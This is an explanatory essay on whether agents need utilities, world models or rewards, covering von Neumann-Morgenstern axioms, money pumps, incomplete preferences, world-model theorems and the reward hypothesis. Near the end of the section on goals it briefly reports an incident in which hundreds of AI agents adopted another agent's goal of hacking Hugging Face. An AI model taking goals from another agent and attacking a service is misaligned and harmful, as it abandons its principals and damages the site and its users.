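The fact that crickets, mice and programs learn from reward doesn't prove that every possible agent must treat some outcomes as better than others. Decision theorists have tried to prove something close to this from a few assumptions about consistent choice, without mentioning brains or evolution. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if it gave each outcome a number and chose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. In newer theorems, researchers assume that an agent succeeds at certain tasks and deduce what it must contain.

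### Four axioms and a number

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the axioms, which in plain words are:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries. It either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
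- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

Suppose a woman prefers a day at the beach to the cinema, and the cinema to staying at home. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. She then chooses between the cinema for certain and a gamble that leads to either the beach or home. If the chance of the beach is 90%, she gambles, and if the chance is 50%, she goes to the cinema. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 70%, the cinema has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

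We can use these numbers to predict choices she has not yet made. A coin toss between the beach and the cinema has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If she obeys the axioms, she will prefer the coin toss to an 80% chance of the beach and a 20% chance of home, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, home becomes 20, the cinema 90 and the beach 120. The 70% gamble is then worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, which still equals the utility of the cinema. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mark the border between pleasure and pain.

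A utility function can score a whole history at once, whereas rewards arrive step by step and add up, so expressing preferences as a sum of rewards requires further axioms. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward, to a much wider class of utility functions.

The theorem also doesn't prove that an agent must prefer anything. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every axiom, and its utility function gives every outcome the same number. The theorem describes the form of a ranking that obeys the axioms, so a separate argument is needed for why an agent should obey them.

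### Paying to go in circles

The usual reason is that an agent that breaks the axioms can lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because of the prestige, but prefers C to A because it pays much more.

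The dean charges $20 for every change of contract. The academic starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

If the academic knew about all the offers in advance, they could avoid this. They would see that accepting B leads to paying for A again and would stop at C, having paid only for a change that was worth the money.

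Gustafsson therefore describes a version that also works on people who think ahead. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. The first is to keep A for a $20 fee, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap A for C for free. An academic who refuses all three keeps A without paying. At the third offer, the academic would take C, which they prefer to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B. If the academic prefers A minus $20, they pay to keep A when they could have kept it for free.

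Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents with circular preferences, leaving agents that behave as if they maximised something. This is plausible for an agent that trades with clever opponents. But an agent may never lose anything by having circular preferences about things that nobody trades.

### Leaving some things unranked

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will act against its own interests unless it acts as if it is maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and money-pump arguments, which are, rely on further assumptions about how agents choose.

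Thornley mainly challenges completeness. He imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person may have no preference between them without considering them equally good. If they were equally good to that person, adding a dollar to the egg would make the person prefer it. A person who still has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

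Such a gap seems to leave an agent open to loss. Suppose the agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but after both it has lost a dollar.

Thornley proposes a rule under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. It avoids the loss without ever deciding whether the egg or the album is better. Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and plans for them.

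The rule prevents losses but not missed gains. Suppose the second swap offers the egg plus a dollar. An agent that refuses the album at the start keeps the plain egg and misses the dollar. To avoid this, it must compare whole plans and reject any plan that leads to a worse result than another. It can also do this without ranking the egg against the album.

Gustafsson's book contains a harder trap for agents with gaps. In terms of Thornley's example, the agent starts with the egg and receives up to four offers:

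| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has the egg minus $1 | It goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | It has the egg minus $2 | It goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | It has the album | It goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | It has the album minus $1 | It keeps the egg |

At offer 4, the agent has no preference between the two results, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that a careful agent would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again the agent might choose either. By the same reasoning, refusing offer 1 risks losing $2 and can't lead to anything better, so the agent pays $1. It could have kept the egg without paying by refusing every offer.

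Thornley's rule also protects the agent here. Once it has refused the album, it won't accept the album minus $1, so it can safely refuse everything and keep the egg. Gustafsson would object that options the agent has already turned down are sunk costs, and that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get.

Thornley has the better argument about what a competent machine must be like. Gustafsson's conclusions are about what rationality requires, and an agent that consults its past refusals may well break one of those requirements. But the agent keeps its money, and a programmer could make it work this way by storing a list of the options it has refused.

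Some critics reply that such an agent completes its ranking as it trades. Within one series of trades, its choices can look like those of an agent that ranks every outcome. But in the next series it may make the opposite choice between the same two unranked outcomes, so there may be no single utility function that fits both series.

Gambles cause further trouble for incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right box, plus a dollar, so it seems better. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Under the "Never Worse Principle", an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative, so it should not disprefer the right box.

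*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory combining this principle with incomplete preferences violates transitivity, which exposes the agent to a more serious money pump. Thornley's proof assumes transitive preferences, so it doesn't cover such an agent. The agent could escape by giving up the principle and taking the dollar.

Completeness is still disputed. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) defends it, while *Choices without preferences* (2025) calls it "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible". The 2025 paper uses incomplete preferences to explain apparent mistakes such as the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Someone with no preference between a mug and $5 can reasonably keep whichever they already have.

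Continuity is also open to doubt, and Gustafsson himself finds only an "almost" money-pump argument for it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that a robot that must obey an instruction to shut down should have preferences that violate continuity. The robot would order outcomes as a dictionary orders words, so no amount of success at a lesser aim could make up for failure at a more important one. It would still rank outcomes as better or worse, although an ordinary utility function couldn't represent the ranking.

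A competent agent therefore need not rank all outcomes on one scale, but it must rank some as better or worse than others. Even Thornley's agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar. Without any such preferences, it would count no outcome as a loss and would have no reason to choose one action over another.

### Does the ranking exist inside the agent?

An agent that obeys all four axioms need not contain a utility function. The theorem takes the agent's preferences as given and constructs numbers that reproduce them, so it shows only that the agent ranks its options as if it were using a utility function.

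An observer of a thermostat set to 20°C could give each temperature a utility equal to minus its distance from 20, so that 17°C gets −3 and 19°C gets −1. If the room is at 18°C, and heating would raise it to 19°C while waiting would let it fall to 17°C, the thermostat turns on the heater, as a maximiser of this utility would. It does so because it closes a switch whenever the room is colder than its setting, without predicting either temperature or comparing −1 with −3.

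Levine suggests connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. A maximiser that understood the change would leave the air conditioner off in a cold room, but the thermostat turns it on, and the colder the room gets, the longer the air conditioner runs. The utility function described the thermostat and heater together, so it no longer fits once the heater is replaced.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to give an as-if description, with a utility function and a set of beliefs, even to a policy that chooses actions at random. One way is to assign every outcome the same utility, which makes every choice equally good.

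The same behaviour can also fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. A robot that turns left at a junction may be looking for coffee and expect it on the left, or be looking for tea and expect that on the left. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour requires further assumptions.

Some theories describe goals without using utility. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. Suppose the distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.1 for warmth and 2.3 for cold. The agent tries to keep its expected surprise low, for example by putting on a coat, and also seeks informative observations. Levine shows that keeping expected surprise low amounts to maximising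 a utility equal to the logarithm of the probability. An agent designed this way has no reward signal, but it still ranks warm above cold.

Gustafsson thinks preferences are psychologically real. In his view, an agent prefers X to Y if it would mentally rank X above Y when comparing them. It need not store every ranking in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. LeCun's proposed agent meets this standard because it scores the situations its world model predicts. The thermostat does not, because it can't compare two hypothetical temperatures.

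### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that an agent is good at reaching goals and prove something about what it has learned. They make no assumptions about rational preferences. The agent can fully observe its situation, and each action leads to each possible next situation with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal as an input, and there is no reward function. The goal may be a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. In one example, a robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer may be the better option.

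The agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction R, called its regret. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and R is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time.

The proof uses goals that work like bets, and Nayebi (2026) gives a simple version in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to know whether the agent has learned this. The agent must first press one of two buttons. The left button is a bet that at most k of the next n pushes will open the door, and the right button is a bet that more than k will. The agent then pushes the door n times and succeeds if its bet was correct.

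The observer repeats this for every k from 0 to n. With ten pushes, an agent that bets as well as possible presses the right button seven times, for k = 0 to 6, and the left button from 7 onward. Nayebi's formula subtracts a half from this count of seven and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent presses the right button 70 times, and the estimate is 69.5 / 100 = 0.695. The observer can make these estimates of how the door behaves without seeing it open.

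Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover every transition probability P in this way, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − R))]

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. For P = 0.7 and R = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it still does reasonably well, compared with the best possible agent, at very long tasks.

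An agent that needs to succeed only at the next step can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the method recovered a more accurate model from their choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as goals got longer, about as fast as the theorem predicts.

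This is stronger than an as-if description, because the recovered model matches the real world, and a random policy would not reveal it. But the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan. A very large table of good moves would also satisfy the theorem without ever simulating the future.

### Memory and changing conditions

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their situation and do well only on average. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the work of Richens and colleagues in this direction.) He measures how much each wrong bet costs:

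regret = 1 − (agent's chance of success) / (best possible chance of success)

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. An agent that bets on it nine times out of ten, and against it otherwise, wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Its regret is 1 − 0.74 / 0.8 = 7.5%. If the event has a 51% chance, an agent that always bets against it still wins 49% of the time, and its regret is only about 4%. An agent with low regret must therefore know which events are clearly likely or unlikely, but it may be wrong about events whose chance is close to 50%.

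Good performance can also require memory. Suppose two corridors look the same, but turning right gives a robot an 80% chance of reaching a charger in one and a 20% chance in the other. A robot that can't remember how it got there has to treat the corridors alike, so it wins half of its bets if it visits each equally often. A robot with memory can win 80%. The robot without memory therefore has a regret of 1 − 0.5 / 0.8 = 37.5%, which it can't reduce by choosing differently at the junction.

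The same argument applies to lasting conditions, which Nayebi calls regimes. Suppose a path is usually passable in the dry season and usually flooded in the wet one, and a robot has to choose its route before it can see the path. A robot with low regret must keep some internal variable that tracks the season. Because such variables can influence many decisions at once, Nayebi compares them to emotions and to the signals that regulate the body, but he does not claim that they involve feelings.

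The proof requires only a condition that changes which bet is right, so this comparison does not show that any capable agent needs something like drives. A record of the season is enough, and a robot can record that it is the wet season without fearing floods. Hunger also gives an animal information about a lasting condition, but it makes the animal want food as well, which the theorem does not require.

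Nayebi also identifies things an agent can perform well without knowing. An agent that puts the chance of an event at 60% and one that puts it at 80% will make the same simple bet. To tell them apart, an observer has to offer each agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances. Suppose ten lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that puts the event at 72% will bet on the event over the seven lotteries up to 65%, and choose the other three lotteries over the event. The observer then estimates the agent's belief as 7/10, or 70%. The woman choosing between the cinema and the beach revealed a utility in much the same way, but here the lotteries measure a belief.

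Even a perfect model of what each action tends to do would not be enough to work out what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. More generally, what an agent has to represent depends on its tasks. An indoor cleaning robot, for example, can do its job well without tracking the seasons.

### Where the goals come from

The goal is an input to these theorems, so they do not prove that an agent has values of its own. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. The new theorem recovers the world model from the policy and the goal, so the observer must already know the goal.

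The agent at the door would bet that few pushes succeed or that many do, depending on which was more likely to fulfil the goal it was given. If it were given the opposite goal, it could use the same knowledge of the door to pursue that just as well. This fits Hawkins's idea that one map can serve opposite purposes, and it suggests that an agent must learn the map to do long tasks, but doesn't have to adopt any particular purpose.

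The theorems' definition of competence still ranks achieving the goal above failing. An agent with low regret behaves roughly as if success had a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Because the theorems assume this ranking, they can't be evidence for it. They also don't show that the agent stores an estimate of how good each option is. The maintenance robot has to act on the plan more likely to work, but some learning algorithms do this without keeping a table of values.

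Zador and LeCun expect people to supply a machine's goals. The theorems are compatible with that, and equally compatible with goals from other sources. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that came from another AI agent. The goal was to hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

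## Can every goal be written as a reward?

A competent agent has to rank some outcomes above others, but that doesn't mean it has a reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, and intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy proposed, then anyone who fully solved reinforcement learning would have built AI.

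Whether the hypothesis that every goal can be written as a reward is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a fixed way of behaving, the hypothesis is true but nearly trivial. If it is a ranking of everything that might happen, the hypothesis holds under five conditions. If it is a set of acceptable ways of behaving, the hypothesis is false.

### A reward for any behaviour

Suppose a robot's goal is simply to follow a certain policy, which picks one action in each situation. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that a suitable reward always exists:

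r = +1 if the action is the one the policy would take, and −1 otherwise

If a robot's policy is to drive into the same wall ten times, and its reward function gives it 10 points for following that policy and takes away 2 points for any other action, then the robot maximises its reward by hitting the wall.

"Every agent maximises some reward" is therefore true of this robot, but it would be just as true if the robot avoided the wall, so no such behaviour could contradict it. We also have to know what the robot does before we can write its reward, so we can't use the reward to predict what it will do. By contrast, a chess program's reward of 1 for a win is far shorter than a list of the program's moves, and it lets us predict that a good program will usually capture an undefended queen, even in a position that nobody has seen before.

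In *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on a 2016 essay, Matuschak writes that Sutton thinks a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to see it as having one. The chess reward passes this test, but a reward that merely copies the policy does not, because the observer learns nothing new from it.

The copying reward works only for policies without randomness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The expected reward of this policy is the average of the rewards for the three moves. If those rewards differ, always playing a move with the highest reward is better, and if they are equal, every policy is equally good, so no reward can make the random policy the only best one.

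### When a ranking of histories becomes a reward

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The ordering also covers lotteries over histories. If it obeys the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far.

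But this reward may depend on the entire past, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee that such a reward exists.

For example, suppose a traveller is equally likely to have a wonderful holiday, worth 10, or a dull one, worth 2. One of them will start with an hour's wait at the airport, worth −1. If the wait comes before the wonderful holiday, the expected total is ½ × (−1 + 10) + ½ × 2 = 5.5. If it comes before the dull one, the expected total is also ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1 + 2) = 5.5. Without discounting, the axiom requires the traveller not to care which holiday the wait delays.

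With discounting, the traveller may care. If the wait halves the value of whatever follows, it is better to delay the dull holiday. But the wait must then shrink every difference between futures by the same factor. The holidays differ by 8 without the wait, so they must differ by 4 after it. In symbols,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a step, h is the history that follows it, and u is utility. Unlike the usual discount factor, γ(t) can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward and discount of this kind exist if and only if the preferences obey all five axioms. They have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

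A preference for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a diner prefers meat for dinner after fish at lunch, and fish for dinner after meat at lunch. Let d be the utility of a fish dinner minus the utility of a meat dinner, with no lunch beforehand. The axiom requires the difference after either lunch to be d multiplied by some number from 0 to 1. But the diner's preferences make it negative after a fish lunch and positive after a meat lunch, and no value of d allows both.

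The diner is reasonable and can obey the other four axioms. A designer can solve the problem by counting lunch as part of the evening's situation, so that the reward is 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch and 0 for one that doesn't. The fifth axiom therefore restricts what a reward may depend on more than what a reasonable agent may want.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result by asking how far an agent may ignore the past. If the past never changes which of two futures the agent prefers, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier for everything that comes later. An ordinary sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity, which says that the past must not change the agent's choice even when each future is only one part of a gamble.

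In a card game where some cards double all later points, 3 points are better than 1 whether or not a doubling card came earlier. But a doubling card can change a player's choice between two coin tosses. In the first toss, heads brings 3 points and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings 1 point and tails brings a separate prize worth 3 points, which is never doubled. After an ordinary card, the first toss is worth 1.5 on average and the second 2, so the player prefers the second. After a doubling card, they are worth 3 and 2.5, so the player prefers the first. This violates additivity, and no plain sum of rewards can represent the player's preferences. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, additivity is equivalent to their fifth axiom without discounting.

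### A task that no reward can express

People would often accept any of several behaviors from a machine. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept and has to write a reward for a learner, Bob. The reward works if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one.

In one of their examples, Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each of two situations, with the same two actions available in both. Suppose Bob is a robot that alternates between a red room and a blue room, regardless of which button it presses, and presses either a left or a right button in each. In the red room, the reward is *a* for left and *b* for right. In the blue room, it is *c* for left and *d* for right.

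| Red room | Blue room | Acceptable? | Reward for one visit to each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | a + d |
| Right | Left | Yes | b + c |
| Left | Left | No | a + c |
| Right | Right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one, because the acceptable pair would then have a larger total. For example, if Alice gives a reward of 1 for left in the red room, 1 for right in the blue room and 0 otherwise, the first acceptable policy earns 2, but the second earns 0, the least of the four. Discounting doesn't help, because it weights the rewards for both buttons in a room equally.

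Swapping the names of the buttons in one room turns the task into "do the same thing in both rooms", which is just as impossible to write as a reward. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the general rule for when a reward can make all acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. The designer must be able to list the good actions for each situation separately, and every combination of listed actions must be acceptable. Alice's goal breaks this rule because she accepts either button in each room, but not every combination of choices across the two rooms.

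Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward existed less often when the policies in a set were less alike. The researchers also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

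Alice's task, like the diner's, can be written as a reward if the reward can depend on memory. If the robot's situation includes the last button it pressed, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever it presses the other one. The example therefore refutes the hypothesis only for rewards that depend on the room alone. But after ten button presses there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and a reward that could differ for each one would be hard to learn from. Alice also has to know in advance which part of the past matters.

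### Several aims in one number

The reward hypothesis is about how to describe goals. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, makes the bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In an interview published by AIhub, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to say that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent.

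TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim almost meaninglessly vague and says the paper offers assertions instead of specific evidence. The triviality result supports this criticism. Since we can write a reward to fit almost any behaviour, finding one that fits an intelligent animal's behaviour proves little. The claim has content only if a simple reward, chosen in advance, leads to many abilities. AlphaZero showed this can happen in board games, but winning at Go requires a much narrower set of abilities than the claim covers.

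Other critics accept that intelligence involves reward but not that the reward is a single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and its relations with others. These critics want a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each aim. "Reward Is Enough" had already argued that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims.

A weighted sum can't represent every compromise, though. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose it can drive in only three ways, and we score just safety and speed. Cautious driving scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, fast driving scores 0 and 10, and moderate driving scores 4 and 4. A passenger could sensibly prefer the moderate trip, but with any weights that add up to 1, it gets a total of 4, while either cautious or fast driving gets at least 5.

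The lower of the two scores for the whole trip still captures this passenger's preference in one number. The moderate trip gets 4 and the others get 0. But this number is a utility for a completed trip, and we can't calculate it by scoring each part the same way and adding the results. If the taxi gets all 4 of its safety points in the first half and all 4 of its speed points in the second, the lower score is 0 in each half but 4 for the whole trip. A reward given during the trip would need to depend on both running totals.

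Vector rewards also make it easier to change priorities. If fuel becomes expensive, a taxi that has learned about fuel and time separately can immediately give fuel more weight, whereas one that has learned only a combined score may need retraining. This is a good reason to build machines with several rewards, but it doesn't show that a single number can't express their goal at any given moment.

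Designers who want a single number still have to find the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes working them out from people's choices. If a passenger would rather arrive five minutes later than have an emergency stop, the penalty for the stop must be greater than the penalty for a five-minute delay. Each choice narrows the range of possible weights. This works well if the passenger has a stable view of how much delay is worth accepting to avoid an emergency stop, but it can't show that every passenger has one.

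### Limits that a penalty can't replace

Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than a single reward, but argue that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon concede that having many drives doesn't defeat the hypothesis, because a formula can combine them. They argue that the real difficulty comes from limits, since an animal's body temperature or water level must stay within bounds for it to survive.

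Suppose an animal can hide safely and find no food, or forage and find 10 units of food with a 2% chance of being killed. It wants as much food as possible on average while keeping its risk of death to at most 1%. Foraging exceeds the limit, so it prefers hiding to foraging. But if it tosses a coin to decide, it gets 5 units on average at a risk of exactly 1%, the most it can get within the limit.

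As with rock, paper and scissors, no reward can make the coin toss the only best choice. The preference also breaks the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an animal that prefers hiding to foraging should also prefer a coin toss with hiding on both sides to one with foraging on one side and hiding on the other, but this animal prefers the second toss.

For a single decision, the defenders of reward have the better case. Once the coin has come up for foraging, the animal faces the same 2% risk it refused before the toss, and if it applied its limit again, it would stay at home. A large penalty for death would express its caution more sensibly. But a limit on average risk makes sense for a delivery company that sends out thousands of robots and must keep its accident rate below a legal maximum.

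### Goods that people may be unable to compare

The completeness axiom causes a more basic problem, because it requires an agent to compare any two histories. Anyone who writes a goal as a reward assumes that such comparisons are always possible. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that happiness and justice may not be comparable, and that there may be no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

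The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that gaps of this kind are common in everyday decisions. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university can tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but Walasek and Brown don't think there is any general "academic quality" that would show whether a 22-point lead in research outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching.

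Walasek and Brown think people in this position rely on rankings, which can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose the university ranks three candidates by research as A, B, C, by teaching as B, C, A, and by administration as C, A, B. If it prefers whoever wins on two of the three criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown think this helps explain why people reverse their preferences in experiments.

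Their evidence is indirect. They admit that it is hard to prove a common scale doesn't exist, and argue instead that many puzzling findings make more sense without one. They also leave out choices between gambles, which are central to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. They do report that the same brain areas respond to the value of money, smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, which many neuroscientists take as evidence of a common scale. But a shared brain area could compare things in different ways on different occasions.

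Hamidi and Deacon make a different argument against completeness, based on evolution. They argue that grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and that there is no fact about which is better. This is true as a comparison between species, but a single grasshopper can still rank everything that might happen to it.

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can answer the evidence about people in two ways. The first relies on the distinction Bowling and colleagues draw between a goal and the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A person with a consistent goal may still choose inconsistently because of poor judgement, so inconsistent choices don't prove that the goal is inconsistent. The second is that the university has to hire somebody, and its decision shows how it weighs research against teaching.

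The second answer is weak, because someone can choose between two things without having compared their value. The university could toss a coin, or decide that this year teaching comes first. The first answer is better, but it shows only that a common scale might exist behind the inconsistent choices. An agent can also be competent without such a scale. Thornley's agent never decides whether the Fabergé egg or the wedding album is better, yet its rule about past refusals protects it from losing money.

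### From a ranking to a number

Even when a goal can be written as a reward, the number means as little by itself as a utility does. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward to the form of a sentence and a preference ordering to its meaning. Two reward functions that rank every policy the same way express the same goal, as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event.

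A small change to a reward can also change the goal. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself each day she runs faster than the day before. She can collect this reward forever by alternating slow and fast days. If she also subtracts points for slower days, in proportion to the time lost, the gains and losses from alternating cancel out. Abel and Ho use this example to explain a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues about which extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

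Going from a ranking to a reward therefore requires more assumptions than going from competence to a ranking. An agent's goal can be written as a Markov reward only if the agent can also compare every pair of histories, treats gambles as the axioms require, and values later events without regard to earlier ones, except where the designer has included information about those earlier events in the situation.

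Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will involve some kind of preference ordering, but they list many ways to express one besides an ordinary reward. A designer can set a satisfactory level instead of a maximum, or rank aims strictly by importance. A rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can require a robot always to return to its charger before starting another delivery. Such a rule ranks histories that obey it above those that don't, without giving the robot points for each step.

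## Can an agent learn and act without representing value?

A robot can follow a rule such as "recharge before the next delivery" without storing a number for how good anything is. Some neuroscientists think people and animals make most of their choices without such numbers too. Others reply that a brain needs a common scale to compare unlike things, and cite brain cells whose activity varies with an animal's preferences. Engineers have built agents that learn without stored values, and some that receive no reward.

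### The case against value in the brain

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, usually assumes that the brain gives each option a number and picks the highest. The numbers form a common currency that puts an apple, an hour's rest and a sum of money on one scale. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain rarely works this way. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item, which is closer to a reward than to an expected return. But a brain that added up future rewards of different kinds would also need a common scale.

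Some choices need no calculation. A person who can have either an orange or a car will take the orange if they are very thirsty and the car if they have to get somewhere. For harder choices, people often use shortcuts. Someone following the "priority heuristic" might compare two flats by rent and decide at once if the rents differ enough. If they don't, the person compares another feature, such as size. This rule reproduces many oddities of human choice. An observer could still work out a value for each flat from the person's decisions, but this would only describe the person as if they had used those values. The economist Milton Friedman compared such descriptions to saying that a skilled billiards player shoots as if he had worked out the geometry.

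Hayden and Niv doubt that brain recordings show a common currency for value. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just behind the eyes, respond more strongly to options that an animal prefers, which seems to support the idea. But in an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to the same option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a common currency should give each option a value before the comparison. Other neurons in the area fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to value. Attention and vigour also increase with value, so a neuron that tracks either one can appear to track value.

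Hayden and Niv therefore propose a stricter test. Suppose a monkey has learned that two symbols each signal 0.1 ml of juice and a third signals 0.2 ml, but has never seen the first two together. If its neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond to that pair as they do to the third symbol. The test is valid even if the monkey cares less about each extra drop, because the total amount of juice is the same. In 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

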